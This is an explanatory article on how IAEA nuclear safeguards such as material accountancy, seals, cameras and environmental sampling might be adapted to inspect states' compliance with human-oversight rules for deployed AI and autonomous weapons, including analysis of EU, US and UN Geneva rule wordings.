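# International inspection of deployed AI systems: verifying human oversight on the nuclear safeguards model

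## How nuclear inspectors check a state's promises

International inspection of deployed AI systems is a proposed form of arms control. States would agree to limit how they use certain AI systems, and outside inspectors would check their compliance. One such limit is a requirement for human oversight, meaning that a person must approve, supervise or be able to stop what an AI system does, for instance before a drone fires on a target. No organization does this for AI today. The usual model for one is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors have checked for some sixty years that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons.

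In arms control, verification means gathering information and using it to judge whether a state is keeping an agreement. (In software engineering, it means showing that a program meets its specification.) Judging is harder than gathering the information because inspectors cannot observe compliance directly. They have to infer it from evidence such as the condition of a seal or the weight of a canister, and a state that is cheating will work hard to mislead them.

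### How much verification is enough

A state that gives up a weapon while its rival secretly keeps one is worse off than if neither had promised anything. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that when monitoring is weak, states risk less by cheating and have more reason to cheat, in case their rivals already are. Good monitoring weakens both motives.

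No monitoring catches everything, so negotiators need a standard for what is good enough. The best-known one goes back to Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator of the Cold War. As Fetter (1998) summarizes it in a draft on verifying deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, the parties must be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the cheater the benefit. A breach too small to change the military balance can therefore go unnoticed without the agreement failing. But detecting a significant violation only after the cheater has benefited counts as a failure, however solid the proof.

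In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA likewise says that absolute assurance is impossible. It aims instead to provide "credible assurances" and deterrence through the risk of early detection, though it adds that nobody can really quantify the deterrence.

### A year of safeguards

The IAEA's nuclear verification work, called "safeguards," runs in a yearly cycle. The agency's *Safeguards explained* divides the cycle into four processes: staff collect and evaluate information about a state, design an approach for that state, plan and carry out the checks, and draw a conclusion.

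A state must sign a safeguards agreement before inspections can start. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept a comprehensive agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on its territory or under its control. The five nuclear-armed members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have only voluntary agreements, under which each state lists the facilities it is willing to open and the IAEA picks from the list. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are both in this second group. The United States has accepted much more intrusive inspection of its missiles, though under treaties with Moscow that let each side inspect the other.

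The state then submits a declaration of how much nuclear material it holds and where, how each facility is laid out, and how material flows through it. Inspectors walk through each facility and compare it with the declared design.

Then they check the quantities. The IAEA likens this work, called material accountancy, to the audit of a bank: inspectors compare the facility's books with what the state reported, and then confirm that the material is actually there. The sum is simple. Take the stock at the start of the period, add receipts, subtract shipments, and compare the result with the stock that inspectors measure at the end:

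material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure only 109 kg, one kilogram is unaccounted for, and somebody has to decide why. The cause may be theft, measurement error, or material stuck in pipes and filters, which the glossary lists as a known contributor to such gaps. Inspectors can count material that comes as separate items, such as fuel assemblies. For powders and liquids, they rely on weighing, radiation detectors, and laboratory analysis of small samples, which is very accurate but destroys the samples.

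The glossary also lists ways to cheat an audit. A state can overstate its shipments, borrow material from another site for the inspection, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. It can take the material all at once or a little at a time.

### Eight kilograms and one month

Safeguards have a numerical measure for each part of Nitze's test, the significance of a violation and the time left to respond. The agency measures the size of a violation against the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% the isotope uranium-235), the figure counts only the uranium-235.

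The agency also sets timeliness goals, which are target detection times for each kind of material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from NPEC, an American think tank on nuclear proliferation, notes that these goals determine how often inspectors visit. The agency sets them using its estimates of conversion time, the time a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The last column below lists the traditional goals, which the agency can relax for states where it has found no sign of hidden activity.

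| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, not in spent fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not in spent fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Either of these in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

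These numbers are less exact than they look. The agency estimates that a state holding plutonium metal could finish the bomb parts well within the month. That estimate leaves out transport and final assembly and assumes the state has already built and tested everything else, so it is close to a worst case. The quantities are also debatable. George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. He estimates that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The threshold therefore depends partly on physics and partly on how much member states are willing to pay, but it still gives inspectors a definite target.

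### Seals, cameras and swabs

Inspectors cannot be at every storage site all year, so between visits they rely on seals and cameras to maintain what the agency calls continuity of knowledge. This means confidence that nobody has touched the material since someone last measured it.

A seal should make it obvious that someone has opened a container, though it does not stop them from doing so. One type, the COBRA seal, uses a cable of many optical fibres. According to the IAEA, closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shone through the cable makes a pattern unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern at installation and again at the next visit, and compares the two pictures.

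The cameras take still pictures at intervals that, according to the IAEA, range from one second to ten minutes or more. An enrichment plant needs short intervals, but longer ones are enough in a store where moving anything takes a crane. Software picks out the frames that show movement, and inspectors check whether the movement matches what the operator reported. Because the camera sits for months in a building that the inspected state controls, much of the engineering goes into protecting it. The IAEA houses its current model in a container that reveals tampering and protects the data with three layers of cryptography.

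Inspectors give states notice of routine inspections. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, quotes the notice periods in the standard agreement as at least 24 hours for some routine inspections and a week for the rest. A day is too short to hide a reprocessing plant, but it could be enough to hide something smaller or a computer file.

Of the inspectors' methods, environmental sampling depends least on the host's honesty. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth swipes, and laboratories look for traces of undeclared material, such as highly enriched uranium in a plant that declared only low-enriched uranium. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, several laboratories analyse the samples independently, and the agency does not tell them where the samples came from. The method works because nuclear processes shed particles, and cleaning every surface in a factory is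 much harder than falsifying a logbook.

At the end of the year the agency combines all this with satellite pictures and whatever else it knows, and draws a conclusion about each state. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the latest totals, taken from a video the agency showed at a symposium in November 2026. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states. It maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Its results for 2024 list over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. That comes to a little over two field activities per location per year, so the agency relies on seals and cameras for most of its monitoring.

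### What Iraq left out

The IAEA requires a state's declaration to be correct, meaning that what the state declared is true, and complete, meaning that it declared everything it should have. It requires both because an audit can establish that the state's records are true but cannot, on its own, find a second set of records.

Iraq showed that a state could run a secret weapons programme even when what it had declared was mostly in order. It was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactor site at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a weapon. Some of the undeclared work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine reason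 to enter. Baker judges that Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, and that this drove governments to strengthen the system greatly.

The IAEA began to fix this in 1993 with a programme whose stated purpose was to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which states sign in addition to their safeguards agreements. A state with a protocol in force has to tell the agency about much more than nuclear material, including its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors also gain access to places where the state has declared no nuclear material.

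If the agency finds no indications of diversion or of undeclared material or activities in such a state, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that *all* nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. This judgement rests on an absence of evidence, and the agency is slow to make it. Of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force in 2024, 75 received the broader conclusion. For 61 others, the agency could conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful activities, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material or activity. The number of broader conclusions had apparently not changed a year later, when a European Union statement to the IAEA's board, published by the EEAS (the EU's diplomatic service), again put it at 75, with 63 evaluations unfinished. Checking whether a state's declaration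 is complete can take many years, compared with one year for checking whether it is correct.

Baker counts no known major failures of the strengthened system, whereas its predecessor repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites. This record is encouraging but limited, because some failures may have gone undetected and Baker finds only a few known attempts at serious violation across the strongest nuclear verification systems. The system also depends on inspectors having access to sites. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the agency had been unable to inspect Iranian nuclear sites affected by the previous year's war.

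In arms control, a challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection that one party to an agreement demands because it suspects another of violating it. Under managed access, the host lets inspectors in but may shroud or withhold secrets that do not bear on compliance.

### The same questions about AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, called model weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, stress that nobody can tell from the weights why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. This is a serious handicap for an inspector, who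 can't answer these questions even with access to the file that contains the weights.

Inference is running a trained model to get outputs or actions from it. An AI agent is a model combined with software that lets it act over many steps towards a goal, by running commands, sending messages or steering a vehicle. Large-scale training and inference both use specialised processors called AI chips. These are expensive (Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost around half a million dollars in 2025), and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Most proposals for AI verification therefore start with the chips, which inspectors can at least count.

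Nearly all the detailed work on verifying AI treaties concerns development, which covers everything up to the finished model, rather than deployment, which is the model's use. Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Monitors would first check whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Running existing models would largely remain legal. Baker also considers only training. Even his example of a rule about autonomous weapons governs how developers train the models inside them.

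A deployment rule, by contrast, limits how anyone may use a finished model, and a human-oversight requirement is one such rule. Checking compliance with it means finding out what happened while the system was running and whether a person could really have stopped it. The size of the training run has almost no bearing on that, and the number of chips may not either, since the same chips can run the same model with a human approving each action or with no human at all. Each of the IAEA's tools therefore has to be assessed separately to see whether it would still work for deployment rules.

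In AI inspection, as in nuclear inspection, the information that would prove a state's compliance may also help its adversary, whatever rule is being checked. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman used it in 2020 to explain why states so seldom agree to arms control. A state that lists its missile bases reassures the other side but also shows it where to strike. AI inspections might expose a model's weights, or the orders a military system was carrying out when the inspectors arrived.

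Baker is fairly optimistic that states can negotiate disclosure of data centre locations. He observes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But his optimism concerns training runs, and it depends on someone first developing ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the data and software on them. A record of how an army uses AI in combat is probably more sensitive than the location of a data centre.

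### An "IAEA for AI"

Scholars had been comparing AI with the early plans for international control of atomic energy for some years before the phrase "an IAEA for AI" caught on, so it is hard to say who first proposed one. In April 2023 the researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel called in *The Economist* for an international agency for AI. A month later Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI made the nuclear comparison famous in a short post, *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for efforts to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In June António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but noted that only member states could create one.

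OpenAI's proposal would give an international agency authority over AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system. It would deal with existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. The proposal does not explain how an inspector would tell whether developers were obeying a deployment restriction. The only practical means of checking it includes is tracking computing power and energy use, which can show that a data centre is busy but not whether anyone approved what the machines were doing.

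## Writing a human-oversight rule that can be inspected

How negotiators word a human-oversight rule largely determines whether an inspector could find out if anyone approved a machine's actions. A promise not to build nuclear weapons is hard to check directly, but the promise to accept safeguards stands in for it, and inspectors can check that one by weighing nuclear material. Nobody has yet found a good stand-in for human oversight, and the existing rules on it were not written for foreign inspectors.

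### Existing wordings

The most detailed rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and obliges developers to build them so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other features. With some exceptions for police and border work, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the system's logs must identify who confirmed it. An inspector could check that by counting the names in the logs. Checking whether people can oversee a system "effectively" is harder, because someone has to decide how much oversight is enough. Article 14 was due to apply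 from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The act exempts military systems.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department decides what is appropriate, and the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Judgment is also a weaker requirement than control, since a commander can exercise it in deciding to launch a weapon and then have no further say. An inspector could confirm that senior officials had reviewed a weapon, as the directive requires in some cases, but would have no independent standard for assessing whether the level of judgment was appropriate.

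In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement includes no definitions or verification measures. To check compliance, inspectors would have to examine nuclear command systems, which are among the most secret things a state owns. They would also need to know where "the decision" begins. If software filters the warning data and ranks the options, and a president with only a few minutes to decide picks the top one, a human has kept control in the literal sense. The statement has some value as a public norm, but each side is relying on the other's assurance that it will comply.

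Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, traces to the advocacy group Article 36. The word "meaningful" rules out a person who merely presses a button when told to, but an inspector would still need a way to recognize such a person.

### The text from Geneva

The main attempt at an international rule comes from a UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons and has no inspectorate. In September 2026 the group adopted elements for a possible future agreement. But in November Russia refused to let the treaty's members "negotiate" one, Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

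The group's definition, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes, covers any combination of weapons and technology capable of selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The group's chair stated on record that the definition depends on what the system can do, whatever its designers intended. This creates two problems for an inspector. First, as Sauer points out, almost any weapon can have autonomous functions, and nobody can tell from the outside how far it depends on human input. Second, there may be no single object to inspect. In a modern military network, one sensor may spot a target, a distant computer may confirm it and the closest weapon may fire. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* argues that under the new definition, the combination that counts as the weapon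 can change with circumstances, so it cannot always be identified in advance.

Delegates also argued over word order. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The adopted version refers to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old phrase might suggest "ongoing human control over the operation of the system", according to an automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026). Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a military needs. The change matters to an inspector, who would naturally look for a person exercising control under the old phrase. Under the new one, a state could offer a software boundary as the control and a planning meeting from the week before as the judgment.

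An earlier draft, from July 2026, was more specific about what control involves. A statement to the group, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), describes four components:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command;
- limits on such things as target type, time, area and number of engagements;
- assurance that only a human can change the target or the mission;
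- the ability to deactivate the weapon.

The adopted report still lists measures, but states never agreed on how binding such measures should be. In the debate, Canada denied that they were cumulative obligations, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) insisted that all were required. The ICRC's delegate also acknowledged that the measures set no maximum area or duration, and that some require only that a user *can* do something. An inspector could confirm that a drone had a geographic limit but would have no maximum to compare it with.

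The wording most useful to inspectors was twice dropped from the draft text on autonomous weapons. Early in 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that drafters had deleted a requirement for the weapons' effects to be "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible. By July a similar requirement was back, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep it. The final text leaves out all four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Traceability matters most for inspection, because it would let someone reconstruct afterwards what a weapon did and on whose authority. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the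 High Contracting Parties*, the remaining requirement is that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood", presumably by the state that uses them.

The chair also removed a clause on hardware from the December draft. Under the clause, states were to refrain from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring weapons that they could not use lawfully. The United Nations transcript of another sitting shows that the chair removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Inspectors can count stockpiles, although lawyers would first have had to decide which weapons to count.

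Some governments do not want outside inspection. According to the United Nations transcript of the closing debate, Türkiye stated that nothing in the report obliges a state to share source code or training data. Russia told a later meeting that states should choose their own forms and methods of control. If each state does so, inspectors will have no common standard to apply.

### Approval, supervision and limits

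"Human control" can refer to three quite different arrangements, and they leave different evidence.

The strictest of the three rules gives an inspector the most to check. It requires a person to approve each action before the machine takes it. For a weapon, there should then be one approval for every shot, so an inspector could compare the two totals much as a nuclear inspector compares receipts with stock.

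Alternatively, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. When things go well, the supervisor does nothing, so the record is the same whether or not they were paying attention. An inspector can test the stop button, but can learn little about the supervisor from months in which nobody pressed it.

In the third arrangement, control by limits, someone decides beforehand where the weapon may operate, for how long and against what, and the weapon picks its targets within those limits. The Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area and attacks radars without supervision, works roughly this way. Limits suit inspectors because they are set before launch and can be kept on file afterwards, but no person looks at the target before the weapon hits it.

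Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that states need to combine limits on how they use a weapon, human supervision, and control of the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out of the area. That seems right as policy, but for a treaty, somebody has to specify which combination applies to which weapon.

Requiring approval for everything would be simpler, but armies would not accept it. Singapore's delegate in Geneva gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and a human probably could not usefully intervene. Sauer lists Phalanx and Patriot among existing defensive systems that can fire without human input. A treaty would presumably allow these systems under limits and keep the approval rule for weapons such as attack drones. States would then have a reason to declare attack drones as defensive systems,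 and inspectors would have to check whether each weapon was classified correctly.

Drafters also have to say when the person must act. Sauer describes an attack as a sequence of finding, fixing, tracking, selecting and engaging a target. If a rule requires approval only for engagement, software may have chosen every target the operator sees.

### What "a human was in control" asserts

A state that says a human was in control makes at least five separate claims. The table shows what an inspector with good access could see for each.

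| Claim | What an inspector could see | What the inspector would still have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| A control channel exists | The control station, the link, and a demonstration | That the systems in the field match the one on show |
| A person used it | Logins, approvals with times, staff rosters | That a person gave the approval, and not a script |
| The person had time and information | Time between request and answer, systems per operator, the operator's screen | That the person understood what was on the screen |
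| The person could have refused | Standing orders, past refusals, what happened to those who refused | That pressure from above did not make refusal unthinkable |
| Refusal would have worked | A test in which the operator refuses and the machine stops | That it would also work in combat, or after a software change |

The first and last claims are mostly about equipment, and inspectors can test equipment. The ones in between are about people, and the evidence for them is much better at disproving oversight than at proving it. Suppose the records show that one operator approved 2,880 strikes in an eight-hour shift. That is an average of ten seconds each, with no breaks, and an inspector could reasonably conclude that nobody was weighing those decisions. But if the average had been ten minutes, the operator might still have been reading a magazine. (People who supervise machines often defer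 to them even when they have time to think.)

The number of refusals is also hard to interpret. An operator who has approved all of the last 4,000 requests may be approving them without checking, or the software may be good enough that all the requests were sound. To tell the difference, an inspector would need to know how many of the requests should have been refused.

Drafters in Geneva saw part of this problem, and in July 2024 they extended their draft's description of autonomous weapons to include those needing "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 welcomed the addition in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) as a guard against loopholes and bad-faith readings. The phrase describes the abuse accurately, but an inspector would still need a test for "nominal".

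### Rewriting one rule

Take the rule "humans shall retain control of the drone". To make it checkable, a drafter might replace it with these four clauses (the numbers are only illustrative):

1. The drone fires only after it receives a coded approval for that one shot from an operator on a declared list.
2. The control station shows the operator the target for at least 20 seconds before it accepts an approval, and no operator handles more than two drones at once.
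3. The drone breaks off its attack within two seconds of a stop command, and whenever it has been out of contact for ten seconds.
4. Before launch, a person sets an area of at most 25 square kilometres, a limit of two hours and a list of permitted target types. The drone cannot fire outside these limits, and only a person can change them.

An inspector with access to the drone, its control station and its records could check much of this, but each clause leaves part of the original rule's purpose unmet.

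The original rule was meant to ensure that a person decides whether to kill. Clause 1 ensures only that a message is sent from that person's account, which could happen even if the operator was under orders to approve everything or a technician had written a script to send the codes. The clause also doesn't cover the software that selected the targets shown to the operator.

Clause 2 requires a minimum number of seconds as a substitute for attention. Twenty seconds may be plenty for a tank in open desert but far too few for a street where someone may be trying to surrender. A unit in a hurry will probably treat the minimum as the normal time.

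Clause 3 still provides the power to stop an attack, but that power is much more limited because a stop command has no effect on a missile the drone has already fired. Under the provision on lost contact, an enemy could disarm the drone by jamming its link, so armies would press for an exception. But a drone allowed to keep attacking after it loses contact with its operator is an autonomous weapon.

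Clause 4 replaces a judgment about a particular attack with a set of limits. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to carrying passengers. The bus may still be inside the area, within the two hours and on the target list. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would make the clause safer and easier to check, since inspectors could look for objects such as buses on the target list. But it would not ensure that anyone had considered whether civilians were near a tank before it was attacked.

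A bored conscript can satisfy all four clauses by approving every request at the twenty-first second, and a careful crew still breaches the rule if it finds a way to approve an obvious target after fifteen seconds.

### Precise rules and broad ones

Some people conclude from examples like this that precise technical rules are a mistake. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that new rules focus on human obligations and responsibilities instead of technological fixes, so that the rules stay relevant as technology changes. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposes a general obligation to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force". Because this obligation applies to conduct rather than to a particular device, a state can't satisfy it by adding a twenty-second timer, and it can close other loopholes that the drafters of narrower rules did not foresee.

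A state accused of breaking a broad rule can always reply that its control *was* meaningful, and an inspector has no measurement to disprove it. A state that expects never to be caught can simply break the rule and has little need to game it, so it helps little that broad rules are hard to game because they give a cheat nothing definite to design around.

Human Rights Watch also proposes adding specific prohibitions to the general obligation, arguing that clear prohibitions are easier to monitor and enforce. The precedent is the treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which bans mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" but not those that a soldier sets off by remote control. The ICRC has proposed nearly the same words for autonomous weapons that target people. An inspector can often tell the two kinds of mine apart by the fuse, though soldiers can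 rig some mines, such as the American Claymore, either way. On a drone, whether a person triggers the weapon may depend on a software setting.

A treaty can contain both kinds of rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, and separately lists particular chemicals that states must declare and inspectors check. The Novichok nerve agents were not on the list in 2018, when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, but the broad ban already covered them. Members added them to the list the following year.

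For human oversight, the equivalent would be a general duty to keep people in control, plus a set of narrow clauses like the four above that inspectors report on and members can revise. This is probably the best arrangement available, as long as everyone understands that a clean inspection report covers only the narrow clauses. The comparison does make the AI case look easier than it is. Laboratories could identify the nerve agent used in Salisbury from samples, but no laboratory can test whether an operator made a real decision. A charge that a state had broken the general duty would have to rest on records, witnesses and leaks.

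## Which nuclear inspection tools work on AI

The IAEA built its methods around a material that inspectors can weigh and nobody can duplicate. A commitment to human oversight of AI involves chips, files, drones and operators, and a method that works for one may be useless for another. It therefore makes more sense to assess each nuclear inspection tool separately than to ask whether AI resembles uranium.

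### Krawec's 24 tools

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She grouped the tools by whether their information comes from the state itself, the agency's own inspections, or other sources such as news reports and tips from other governments. For each tool, she judged how technically difficult an AI counterpart would be, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it, and whether it could start within a year. She discussed three of the tools in detail.

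She rates an open-source database as highly feasible. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity twice a day, and analysts keep or discard each item. An AI version could follow model releases, patents, chip shipments and leaks. Independent researchers could build it without any state's permission.

Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states voluntarily send trade data to the IAEA. AI developers already publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results, and they could add incident reports or news of outside audits. But this works only while the companies are willing. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

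Krawec gives hardware inventories a low rating because no organization exists that could demand them. A nuclear facility must give the agency an itemized list of its material, and a data centre could likewise submit a confidential list of its chips, servers, memory and networking equipment without technical difficulty.

Her ratings therefore measure how soon someone could start using each tool, not how much an inspector would learn from it. An inventory that inspectors have checked is much better evidence than press cuttings. If states signed a treaty and created an inspectorate, the main obstacle to inventories would disappear, but press coverage would still be patchy.

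Krawec applies the tools to model development and computing hardware. Of the three she discusses, only the database would cover deployment. It might include a brochure for a drone that needs no operator, or a soldier's account of how his unit works in practice, but it would not show what happens on an ordinary day. A state could volunteer figures on how many drones each operator handles, but it would presumably choose figures that make its oversight look good. The hardware inventory would provide no information about human oversight.

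### Counting chips

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material, and the IAEA's material balance (opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and closing stock) works on them without any change. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 100,000 AI chips, receives 8,000 and ships out 3,000. It should have 105,000, but inspectors count 104,850:

100,000 + 8,000 − 3,000 − 104,850 = 150

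The gap of 150 chips is about 0.14% of the stock. A gap that size would mean little at a uranium enrichment plant, where the IAEA's glossary puts the expected measurement uncertainty at about 0.2%. But chips are separate items, and a count of items should show no gap at all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats any gap in an item count as a serious problem, because either items have been lost, diverted or misplaced, or the bookkeeping is bad. The 150 chips may be dead ones that a technician threw out without logging them, or they may be running somewhere else.

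A host could cheat on the count with tricks that the glossary lists for nuclear fuel, such as borrowing chips from another site for the day or filling a rack with dummies. To prevent this, the inspectorate would need a register that uniquely identifies every chip and tracks it from the factory. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, treats a chip register as the counterpart of material accountancy and judges that it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Tracking would be easier because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations brief. However, border detectors could not pick up chips by their radiation, as they can plutonium, because chips emit none.

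Even a perfect count of chips shows only where they are. Inspectors would need other methods to find out what the chips are running, and still others to find out whether anyone is supervising it.

For a human-oversight rule, accountancy may be more useful when applied to ammunition. If a drone unit's stock is down by 40 missiles and its records contain 37 approvals, someone has to account for the other three missiles. This could work after a small operation. In a large war, depots burn and units lend each other missiles, so even an honest army's records would probably not balance. The method also doesn't work for AI agents that send messages or move money, because they use up nothing that an inspector could count.

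### A copied file leaves nothing missing

Accountancy works on plutonium because anyone who takes some leaves less behind, but the same sum cannot detect copying of model weights. A data centre might start the year with one file of weights, receive and ship none, and still have one file when inspectors check at the end. If a technician had copied the file onto a portable drive in March and taken it home, the sum would still come to zero, even if he had made a hundred copies.

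*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the size of the leading open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) at around one terabyte, which fits on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp. Weights this easy to carry also defeat one of the most intrusive tools in nuclear arms control. Under the START I treaty, American and Russian inspectors kept a round-the-clock presence at certain of each other's sites. They inspected every vehicle and container large enough to hold a treaty-limited item, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Such inspections would catch a truckload of servers, but inspectors would have to search everyone's pockets to find a memory card holding a model's weights.

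It is no easier to prove that a model has been deleted. Developers train a large model on many machines at once and save intermediate versions, so copies exist in many places before the model is finished. Barnett concludes that nobody yet knows how a state that has deleted every copy could prove it to another state. Ansari notes that the size of the files may make unauthorized copying somewhat easier to spot. That helps a company guard against theft, but a government hiding a copy of its own model controls the security staff who would spot the copying.

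Inspectors can confirm that a file of model weights is the one the state declared. They would compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the hash from their last visit. This check serves roughly the same purpose as using a radiation detector to tell a real fuel assembly from a dummy. It lets inspectors verify that a state's declaration of model weights is correct, but not that it is complete.

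### Seals, swabs and meters

Nuclear seals work only partly on AI systems. Ansari would hold AI hardware to the same standard as a nuclear seal, which must reveal tampering but need not prevent it. A state with a good semiconductor laboratory could open and rewire one chip, but rewiring thousands would be impractical. Ansari worries more about a backdoor built into a whole production run at the factory. A nuclear seal usually protects something that is left undisturbed, whereas technicians in a data centre replace parts all the time, and new software can arrive over the network without anyone touching the seal. A camera in the server hall would record who came in, but not what software the machines were running.

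Environmental sampling has no good counterpart in AI inspection. Ansari pairs it with monitoring of electricity use, since both pick up physical traces of activity, but a swab can show what kind of work went on in a room, while a power meter shows only how much electricity the room used. He acknowledges that inspectors cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by power readings alone, and that nobody has published a rate of false alarms. Power readings would be even less help in verifying human oversight, because a model uses practically the same power whether or not a person approves its output.

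| Nuclear tool | Closest AI version | Carries over? | What it could show about human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material balance, for objects | Counts of chips, drones and missiles | Yes | Missiles fired without a recorded approval |
| Comparing a facility with its declared design | Visits to data centres and drone control stations | Yes | That the operator has a screen, a link and a stop button |
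| Open-source database | Database of releases, leaks and videos | Yes | Occasional signs of a breach |
| Seals and cameras | Seals on servers and drones, cameras in server halls | In part | That nobody opened the hardware |
| Measuring declared material | Hashes of declared model files | In part | That the model is the declared one |
| Satellite pictures | Pictures and heat images of data centres | In part | Almost nothing |
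| Material balance, for files | Counts of copies of model weights | No | Nothing |
| Environmental swabs | Power monitoring | No | Nothing |

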